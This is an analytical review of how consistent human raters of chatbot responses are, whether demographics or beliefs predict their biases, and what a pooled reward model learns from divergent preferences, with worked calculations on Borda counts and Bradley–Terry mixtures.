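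The researchers also report that a chatbot's win rate against the same opponent can change by 25 to 40 percentage points from one style to another. This follows almost entirely from how the styles are defined. If we select the votes in which the winner was ahead on communication and tied on everything else, the chatbot that communicates better will have won most of them. Prolific acknowledges that a style is computed from the rating itself and describes a judgment rather than predicting it.

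Prolific also has a commercial interest in these questions. It sells AI developers access to its participants, including for personalization studies that require persistent participant IDs, and it advertises HUMAINE alongside its services for collecting data on "taste" and "judgement". A finding that individuals differ in stable and measurable ways would help sell such studies. This interest is a reason to be cautious about the judgment styles and to take seriously the company's less convenient finding that information about a rater hardly helps predict which response they will choose.

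### Asking the same people again

The direct way to measure consistency is to ask raters the same question again. Two studies from late 2026 did this on a small scale to check data collected for other purposes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one that used personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that reply "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

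These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they knew unusually well what they wanted. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially. If people change their minds about a third of the time even then, single votes on less personal material may be no more reliable. But the study is tiny, so the standard error of the 68% is at least five points, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could easily be due to chance, with 29 cases in one group and 46 in the other. Some of the changes may also have been from a preference to "about the same", which is less serious than a reversal.

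People were more consistent in a study by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in the opposite order. There were 24 repeated judgments for each of three questions:

| Similarity of the responses | Same rating on repeat | Same annotator within one point | Two annotators within one point |
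|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 100% | 78.1% |
| In meaning | 19 of 24 | 100% | 81.5% |
| In form | 18 of 24 | 100% | 84.1% |

Annotators agreed with their own repeated judgments more than with one another's, as we would expect if each person has a stable but slightly different idea of what counts as similar. This is weaker evidence about preferences, because judging whether two texts are alike is a different task from deciding which one we would like to receive. The study also averaged three repeats per annotator for each question, which is too few to identify which annotators are consistent.

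A much larger dataset would not help unless it included repeats. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, divided its human judgments into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 for unlabeled advertising and 0.975 for labeled advertising. These figures show that the average is reproducible, as the researchers intended, but not that individual raters are consistent. If every rater voted by tossing a coin weighted 60 to 40 in favor of the same response, two large halves of the data would still give almost the same average.

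### Three scores for one greeting

The most skeptical account is *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their paper on survey research. They searched existing datasets for people who had judged nearly the same thing more than once. One PRISM participant said "Hello" three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of geocaching 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

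Ghafouri and colleagues call the scores for the greeting "non-attitudes", meaning scores with no opinion behind them. They call other scores "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot. One participant gave both 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which impression comes to mind.

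In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates the inconsistency because, although the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 cases, the responses were identical in only 65. In most of the other 71, the participant was scoring a different text, so a different score was not inconsistent.

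The researchers also report that the scores differed by 23.7 points on average across all 683 cases. That is hard to reconcile with 20% of cases being inconsistent. If the other 80% differed by less than 15 points, the inconsistent ones would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

For their closer analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% can't be generalized to all PRISM scores, because the sample includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice.

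The label "non-attitude" is also a judgment about what the person was thinking, and other explanations are possible. PRISM participants often scored several responses together. If they used the slider to rank those responses, the same greeting might get 100 next to a confused reply and 50 next to a warmer one. Their scores would then be unstable even though their preferences were stable, and comparisons would be more reliable than scores.

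The evidence from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, is easier to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's two scores were usually close. They were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In an extreme case, someone gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. These percentages come from only three pairs, so they could be quite different for other prompts.

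In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So removing inconsistent raters can change the average even if each person's inconsistency is random.

The scale may explain some of this relationship. If a person gives nearly every dangerous prompt a score between 90 and 100, their scores can't vary much. They will look more consistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, even if both have equally settled opinions. We would need repeated comparisons, or scores adjusted for each person's use of the scale, to tell whether consistent raters really have stricter standards.

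Repetition also can't reveal that raters understand "helpful" differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize. Psychologists look for this problem by interviewing people about how they understood a question, or by checking whether groups who otherwise respond alike answer a particular item differently. Asking about several qualities separately may also help. But on the HUMAINE form, a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five answers, so people may mostly have been recording one overall impression.

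### Why knowing the rater barely helps

If people have lasting tastes, information about the rater should help us predict which response they will choose. In HUMAINE it barely did. Measurements of the conversations, such as length, structure and an AI judge's quality scores, predicted about 66% of choices. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point when an AI judge compared the responses directly and was also given the rater's past explanations. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences did not help either.

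Prolific concludes that people who choose a winner mostly agree about which response is better and differ mainly in how they decide. That may be right, but the result is also consistent with real differences in taste. A rough calculation shows that such differences can be very hard to detect in this kind of test.

Suppose the gap that a rater sees between two responses has three parts: one that everyone shares, one that comes from the rater's individual deviations, and chance. If all three follow bell curves, the accuracy of a prediction is

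accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

where s is the share of the variance in the gap that the predictor captures. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to an s of only 0.23. To see what the individual deviations could add, we can borrow the spreads from Community Alignment. We use 0.42 for prose and assume 0.15 for each of the other 31 features, which is in the middle of the range that Movva and colleagues report. We also assume that the features vary independently and that chance takes the form in the Bradley–Terry model.

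| What the predictor knows | s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that everyone shares | 0.23 | 66% |
| Also each rater's exact weight for prose | 0.26 | 67% |
| Also each rater's exact weights for all 32 features | 0.39 | 72% |
| The shared part, and all 32 weights estimated from five comparisons | 0.24 | 66.4% |

With exact weights, knowing the rater would add between five and six percentage points. With weights estimated from five comparisons, it would add less than half a point, because the estimates would be almost entirely noise. HUMAINE found no benefit, but it has only about two decisive votes per person, so we would expect that result even if its raters differed as much as those in Community Alignment. The result mainly shows that a short history is not enough, though the true differences may also be smaller in HUMAINE, where people write about whatever they like and two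 chatbots often give similar answers.

Chance also limits how accurately a model can predict people's choices. If a person picks their favored response with probability p each time, they will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 80%, this equals 68%, the figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Even a predictor that knew those participants perfectly could then be right only 80% of the time. If people were certain about some pairs and chose at random for the others, the limit could be as low as 68%. These participants were not the ones in HUMAINE, and the estimate is imprecise, so we can't conclude that 66% is close to the limit. But we also can't assume that a better model of people's tastes could predict the remaining 34%.

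Prolific also argues that 66% is a natural ceiling because a single factor explains a similar share, 65%, of the variation in answers on the rating form. It says the match is probably not a coincidence, but it could easily be one, because the two figures measure different things. The 65% measures how closely five answers on the same form vary together, while the 66% is the share of choices that a model guessed correctly, where chance would give 50%. If each person picked a chatbot at random and ticked it on every line, a single factor would explain all the variation, but nobody could predict the choices better than chance.

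Prolific's planned repeat study would provide better evidence. If people often reverse their choices, better information about the rater can't help much.

Knowing the rater did help predict whether they would choose a winner or call a tie. Without the rater's history, the AUC was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. With it, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This is the clearest sign in HUMAINE that raters differ in a way that lasts from one comparison to the next. The difference has little direct effect on which responses a reward model learns to favor, because developers often discard ties before training.

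## Whether personal traits predict a rater's bias

Few developers have enough judgments from each rater to estimate that person's bias, but any of them can ask for a rater's age, gender, education and politics. If such traits predicted bias, a short questionnaire could replace dozens of comparisons. But even when groups differ on average, knowing a rater's group may barely help predict that person's bias. A rater's beliefs may be a better predictor than group membership.

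### Guessing one person's habits

According to Prolific, demographics explain about 1% of how people judge in HUMAINE, but this figure is based on how much people write in their optional comments. The company also checked whether demographic groups differ in their style of judgment, such as favoring the winner on every quality. The association (Cramér's V) was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every group was within about a percentage point of its expected share of each style. These results don't show whether, say, older people prefer longer answers, because neither measures what kind of response people prefer.

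Raj tested six traits of PRISM participants: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. None predicted a person's slope. After a correction for the number of tests, only gender predicted the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. If half the participants were men and half women, their average offsets would differ by about three points on the 100-point scale. Accounting for gender reduces the standard deviation of the offsets only from 10.8 points to 10.7.

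A participant's scores vary by about 23 points around their own line, so five ratings should account for about half of the variance in offsets, nearly thirty times as much as gender does. Since the offset cancels in a comparison, the one relationship Raj found would not affect anyone's choices.

With 1,394 participants, the tests that gave these null results would probably have detected a trait that split them into two groups and explained 1% of the variance, but not one that explained much less. The tests also covered only offsets and slopes, which reveal little about a person's tastes.

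### Differences between groups

Movva and colleagues tested whether feature weights in Community Alignment differ by raters' age, country, education, gender or politics. For each feature and trait, they compared a regression with one weight for all raters to a regression with a separate weight for each group. Of the 155 combinations of a feature and a trait, 17 showed a statistically significant difference after correction.

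The clearest association was between raters' politics and the weight they give to cultural or spiritual reflections. Politics was also associated with the weight given to sustainability. Country was associated with the weight given to drafting text in prose and to cautious, traditional advice. Age, education and gender were each associated with whether raters prefer prose or lists, the feature on which individual raters differ most.

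Movva and colleagues give p-values for these differences but not their size or direction, and the p-values are probably too small. Neither regression has a term for the individual rater, so 67 votes by one person count the same as votes by 67 people. This understates the variance of a group's average by a factor of about four for the prose feature, which has a spread of 0.42, and by about 1.8 for features with a spread near 0.22. After a rough correction, the results linking politics to spiritual reflections and country to drafted text remain clearly significant. The three results for prose and lists do not, and may only reflect which raters happened to be in each group.

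Researchers have studied group differences more thoroughly in judgments of safety. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed DICES, a public dataset in which 252 people in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations. Users in these conversations had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, far more than usual.

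Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, except that a mixed group of seven raters raised concerns more often. Combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. But the dataset includes only 24 East Asian raters in total, so the second estimate may depend on a dozen people. Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear because the paper's text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, while a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

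Homan and colleagues report two figures for explained variance, but neither measures the contribution of demographics. Adding traits to their model raised the share of variance it accounted for only from 58.8% to 60.4%. But the model without traits already had a constant for every rater, and those constants absorb any lasting difference between groups, so traits could have mattered a great deal without raising the total. The part of the model without those constants accounts for 28% to 30% of the variance, but it also includes the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect of all and partly reflects different conversations.

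Groups can also differ sharply on particular content. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user came back. Sixteen of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with nine of 25 White raters. Knowing these 48 raters' race would raise our accuracy in guessing their answers from 52% to 67%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. Race alone had no clear effect overall, so few of the other conversations can have divided raters this strongly by race.

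Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five chatbot responses each, mostly to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Such percentages normally refer to odds in the kind of model they used, so if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a given point on the toxicity scale, a man's chance would be about 45%.

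One study tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity predicted how participants rated five qualities, and seven of the 20 combinations were significant. Ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to what most reward models learn, varied only with age. Participants aged 51 to 60 gave lower helpfulness ratings than the youngest group.

### What a two-point tilt can and can't do

Suppose half the raters are British and half are American. British raters pick chatbot A over chatbot B 52% of the time, and American raters do so 50% of the time. If we have to guess a rater's vote without knowing their country, we should guess A, and we will be right 51% of the time. If we know the country, A is still the best guess for a British rater, and either guess is equally good for an American. We will still be right 51% of the time, so knowing the country doesn't make our guesses more accurate.

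Now suppose we want to know whether the two countries differ. The gap is still two percentage points, but chance variation around it shrinks as we collect more votes. The table assumes one vote per person.

| Votes from each country | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2.8 |
| 25,000 | 0.4 points | 4.5 |

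With 100 votes from each country, we couldn't tell the difference from noise, but with 25,000 we would almost certainly detect it. It could also matter in practice, because neighboring chatbots in the crowded middle of a leaderboard may be half a point apart, so two points would move a chatbot four places.

Likewise, the association of 0.05 between demographics and judgment style is too weak to be useful for guessing a rater's style, but it is well beyond what chance would produce in nearly 49,000 votes.

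Prolific uses this distinction to explain a difference between American and British raters. The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher among Americans, while the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher among the British. The company interprets this as American raters leaning slightly toward substance and British raters toward style. That could be right, but the sample for each model is small. With 50,769 decisive votes and 51 models, each model appears in about 2,000 votes, or 1,000 per country if the votes divide evenly. The standard error of the gap for one model is then about two points, so a single model could move several places by chance. A consistent pattern across several similar models is better evidence than a shift in one.

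### When a model learns from one group

A model trained on thousands of judgments can learn a bias that would not help predict a single judgment. Ali and colleagues tested this by training separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated the experiment with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

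Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity (about 3.5 percentage points) than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants'.

These differences could come from how strictly participants rate rather than what they prefer. Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, and training on generous marks is likely to change a model less. We therefore can't conclude that these groups want less emotionally aware chatbots.

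The statistical tests also don't account for chance in which raters were sampled. They measure how consistent the effect is across the seven base models, but all seven learned from the same people, so another sample of women and men might have produced a different gap. Training models on two random halves of the raters would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

Members of the same group did not agree closely with one another either. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learns an average view that many conservatives would not share.

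### The ecological fallacy

Assuming that a person behaves like the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950. "Ecological" here refers to data about whole populations or areas. Two traits can be positively correlated across groups but negatively correlated across individuals, or the reverse.

Suppose raters in one country pick the longer response 60% of the time and raters in another do so 50% of the time. The first country also has more graduates among its raters, so we might infer that graduates like long answers. The full data could look like this:

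| | Share who are graduates | Graduates pick the longer response | Others pick it | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 60% | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Second country | 40% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In both countries, graduates pick the longer response less often than other people do. Something else about the first country raises everyone's preference for length. A developer who saw only the national averages would correct graduates' votes in the wrong direction.

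In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group averages help predict individual judgments of toxic content. They added layers specific to sociodemographic groups to a model that predicts each annotator's labels, but the layers did not significantly improve the predictions.

Information about the individual rater can help more. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave a language model a learned representation of each annotator or of that annotator's other labels. Accuracy improved by up to 17% on datasets with many annotators. With one base model, accuracy at labeling emotions in online comments rose from about 63% to 70%.

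Orlikowski and colleagues worked mostly on different tasks from Deng and colleagues, so their null result and this 17% don't together show that individuals matter and groups don't. On the hate-speech dataset with many annotators, which is closest to toxic content, the better of Deng and colleagues' two representations added only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. For toxicity, information about the individual may also add little, at least in the form these models can use.

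The opposite mistake is to conclude that groups don't differ because traits predict an individual rater's bias only weakly. A test that averaged over thousands of ordinary posts would hide the lynching example, which a safety team would want to know about.

### Beliefs and personality

A rater's beliefs can predict their judgments much better than demographics do, if those beliefs concern what the rater is judging. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how well each trait predicted a person's average rating of how racist those five posts were. The last column is calculated from the correlations and, for gender, from the difference between women's and men's averages.

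| Trait | Direction | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower ratings | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Higher ratings | 28% |
| Altruism | Higher ratings | 19% |
| Conservative politics | Lower ratings | 19% |
| Empathy | Higher ratings | 8% |
| Being a woman | Higher ratings | 3% |
| Being Black | No clear difference | – |

Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did, but race explained only about 1% of the variance in those ratings.

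The strongest predictors measure nearly the same thing as the ratings they predict. The scale for racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will naturally see less racism in a post. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so they may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. Averaging five ratings also removes much of the noise in a single rating.

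The relationships were weaker in a second study under more ordinary conditions, where 173 people rated 571 posts and Sap and colleagues measured each attitude with one question. The coefficient for racist beliefs was −0.185, or about 3% of the variance if the variables were standardized.

The traits that predicted ratings also varied with the content. For posts with swearing but no prejudice, traditionalism predicted who took offense, with a correlation of 0.25. For posts in African American English, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, and Black and White participants did not differ clearly in how offensive they found the posts. A questionnaire that helps predict bias on one kind of content may therefore be nearly useless for another.

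Personality may also predict a rater's bias. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues that links agreeableness and conscientiousness to lenient ratings. They also cite a 2024 finding by Davani and colleagues that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on less social tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

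### Flattery, length and confidence

Most of this research is about toxicity, but developers of reward models also worry about raters who reward flattery, length or a confident tone. The studies above provide little information about who those raters are.

| Tendency | Demographics | Attitudes or personality |
|---|---|---|
| Marking harshly or leniently | Gender predicts it weakly; five other traits do not | Agreeable and conscientious people may be more lenient |
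| Preferring lists to prose | Possible differences by age, education and gender | No test |
| Preferring definite answers to qualified ones | One test, with no clear difference | No test |
| Preferring longer answers | No test | No test |
| Preferring flattery | No test | No test |

Movva and colleagues provide the test for definite answers. One of their features describes responses that make the answer depend on the user's circumstances instead of giving a firm recommendation, and its weight did not differ clearly by any of the five traits. This is only one kind of hedging, and a response can be firm without sounding overconfident. The same regressions control for length with a single weight for everyone, so they can't show whether some groups like long answers more. Prolific measures how flattery and length affect votes in HUMAINE, but its figures are averages over all raters.

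Prolific plans to ask HUMAINE participants about their psychology, attitudes toward AI, decision-making and taste. It expects the answers to predict whether people pick a winner at all and how they weigh different qualities better than they predict which response people choose. To improve on demographics, the new measures only have to exceed an association that the company puts at 0.1.

Community Alignment could fill one gap in the table, because it has responses of different lengths, survey answers and 3,603 raters. If the weight on length has a spread of 0.15 and each rater made 67 comparisons, only about 27% of the variance in the estimated weights would reflect true differences between raters. A trait that explained 2% of the true variance would then explain about 0.5% of the variance in the estimates, and a researcher would need about 1,400 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it.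 Detecting an attitude that explained 20% of the true variance would take only about 140 raters.

Studying flattery would probably require new data, because none of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment describes it. Researchers could show people the same answer with and without a compliment, and ask them separately how much they enjoy praise and how much they trust it.

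## What a pooled reward model learns from raters who differ

A pooled reward model gives each response one score, even when raters want opposite things. To see what that score represents, suppose for now that we have unlimited comparisons from a fixed population of raters who all vote equally often. This is a simplification, because real pools are finite and some raters vote far more than others.

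### Averaging choices instead of weights

Take pairs of equally good responses in which only one has some feature, such as a bulleted list. Rater j gives the feature a weight of b_j and picks the response that has it with probability σ(b_j). The pooled model has a single weight, b. As for a single pair that many people have judged, training settles where the predicted probability, σ(b), equals the share of votes for the response with the feature. That share is the average of the raters' own probabilities, so

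σ(b) = average of σ(b_j)

Pooling averages how often raters choose the feature, then converts that average into a weight. Because σ is nonlinear, the result differs from the average of the raters' individual weights.

Suppose half the raters have a weight of +2 for lists and the other half −1. The first group picks the list 88.1% of the time and the second 26.9%, for an average of 57.5%. A single weight of 0.30 produces that average, although the mean weight is 0.50. Strong preferences count for less because σ flattens out. Doubling the first group's weight to 4 would make it pick the list only 10 percentage points more often.

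If everyone had a weight of 0.30, the votes would also split 57.5% to 42.5%, and the reward model would be identical. A chatbot that mildly favors lists would suit that population well. In the divided population, it would give half the people fewer lists than they want and the other half more.

The pooled weight can even have the opposite sign from the raters' mean weight. Suppose 80% of raters have a weight of −0.5 and 20% have a weight of +3, so the mean is +0.2. The majority picks the list 37.8% of the time and the minority 95.3%. Together they pick it 49.3% of the time, so the pooled weight is −0.03. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes the same problem. One comparison per person reveals the average choice probability, which can fall below one half even when the average preference is positive.

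These figures are for responses that differ by one unit of the feature. If they differ by z units, rater j picks the one with more of it with probability σ(b_j·z), and the best pooled weight changes:

| Difference between the responses (z) | Half at +2, half at −1 | 80% at −0.5, 20% at +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

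No single weight fits all these pairs. More generally, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model does not itself follow that model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training instead finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual vote shares, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. With the raters in the last column, a developer would therefore get a positive weight from collecting pairs with small differences and a negative weight from collecting pairs with large differences.

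The distortion is modest for the spreads that researchers have measured. In Community Alignment, the average weight for prose was −0.37, with a spread of 0.42. If the weights follow a bell curve, the pooled weight is about −0.35 for pairs that differ by one standard deviation and −0.28 for pairs that differ by three. A symmetric spread can pull a pooled weight toward zero but can't reverse its sign. That happens only if the population is lopsided, with a few people caring strongly in one direction and many caring a little in the other.

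### Why pooled training ranks by Borda count

A prompt can have many possible responses, and each then competes with all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled training ranks them by their Borda count, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda:

Borda(A) = average over all responses B of P(A preferred to B)

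Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B, and P(A preferred to A) is set to 1/2. The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that training can give every response whatever score fits best.

The proof extends the calculation above. When the loss is at its minimum, changing any one score can't reduce it further, so for every response A

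average over B of σ(r_A − r_B) = average over B of P(A preferred to B)

The right side is A's Borda count. The left side depends on A only through its score, r_A, and rises with it. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

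Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Suppose also that the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to everyone else, compared with 0 for other content. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm.

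If users always choose what is worth more to them, the grant information gets 20% of the votes. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, against 0.65 for the other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. It would do the same if the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because those students would still cast only 20% of the votes. The problem would go away if the prompts mentioned income, since the reward model could then score the two cases differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

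The Borda winner can also differ from the majority's favorite. In another of their examples, raters choose among three responses:

| Response | Value to 60% of raters | To 30% | To 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. B still gets the highest score, because 90% of raters prefer it to C.

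This result depends on which responses are in the data. If we add two paraphrases of B, A's Borda count becomes 0.58 and B's falls to 0.56, so A wins even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many such near-copies. Developers who reduce each pair to its majority choice before training get a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals a response beats. Here it would select A, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, who are in the minority.

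Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. The respondents had picked an answer rather than compared pairs, so the study shows that real opinions can be divided enough to cause the problem, but not how often it occurs in preference data.

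A neural network also can't score each response independently, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple linear reward model can rank one response below another that every rater likes less. So pooled training approximates the Borda count, but a particular reward model may depart from it.

### When the ranking matches average utility

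Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which pooled training ranks responses by their average utility, where utility is how much a response is worth to a person. Each rater's utility for a response must equal the average plus a deviation, and the deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Roughly, raters must disagree equally about every response, and their disagreements about different responses must be unrelated. The distribution must also meet a weak condition on its shape, which the bell curve satisfies.

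Chance variation could plausibly meet this condition, but differences in feature weights usually don't. If raters disagree about lists, they disagree more about responses with many bullets than about plain text. Also, if Farah dislikes one list, she will probably dislike the next.

The two rankings will still often agree when the condition fails. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximation for a single pair:

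average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gap

Each rater's gap is how much more they value one response than the other, and σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. When raters differ little, the last term is small and pooling comes close to using the average gap. The last term can be larger than the average preference if raters differ a lot.

Better training on the same votes can't solve this. The 80–20 population above splits its votes almost exactly as a population would if everyone in it had a weight of −0.03. The mean weight is positive in the first population and negative in the second, so any method that uses only vote shares must get one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for people who always pick what they value more. Suppose an option is worth +3 to half of them and −1 to the other half, and the alternative is worth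 0 to everyone. The option wins half the votes and has an average value of +1. If it were worth +1 and −3 instead, it would still win half the votes, but its average value would be −1.

Asking each person to repeat the same comparison does provide the missing information, because it shows who chooses consistently. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that we want to detect. One of their methods converts a person's wins and losses into an estimate of the gap:

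estimated gap = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses)

If we apply this to the 80–20 population, the average estimate is negative with three or fewer comparisons per person and positive with four. Even with five, it is only about 0.02, compared with the true value of 0.2. Aiyer and Shao also assume that the repeats are independent, which they won't be if people remember their previous answers.

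Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling can lower average utility. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and consider the worst possible population. If raters choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time, the best response has at most 1.17 times the average utility of the one that pooled training ranks first. If they choose it 99.3% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 6.4. At that rate, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio much below 2.5.

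Noisier raters therefore make the possible loss smaller, because their probabilities stay on the nearly straight part of the curve, where a strong preference still moves their votes more than a weak one. But these figures apply to a developer who just picks the highest-scoring response. Gölz and colleagues show that with the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with how consistently raters choose. If the original model hardly ever writes the best response, training mostly shifts probability among the others, and the reward model may rank those badly.

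### What raters disagree about

All of this would matter little if raters disagreed only by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind Community Alignment) studied real disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

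The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
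| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that individual preferences, rather than mistakes by annotators, cause most disagreements. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. They also classified only disputed pairs, and the responses in undisputed pairs may differ in length just as often. A rater who picked the shorter response might also pick the longer one next week. In the small repeat study, people kept their preference only 68% of the time. The taxonomy does show that the responses in most disputed pairs differ in ways on which reasonable people could have different tastes.

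Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models distinguish disputed pairs from others. The next table shows the average probability the reward model assigned, on MultiPref, to a rater preferring the response it scored higher.

| Raters' judgments | Pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 127 | 79% | 67% |
| Mostly called a tie | 141 | 66% | 58% |
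| Disputed | 178 | 80% | 66% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 74 | 82% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. When Zhang and colleagues tried to identify disputed pairs by their small score gaps, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that output a distribution of scores did better.

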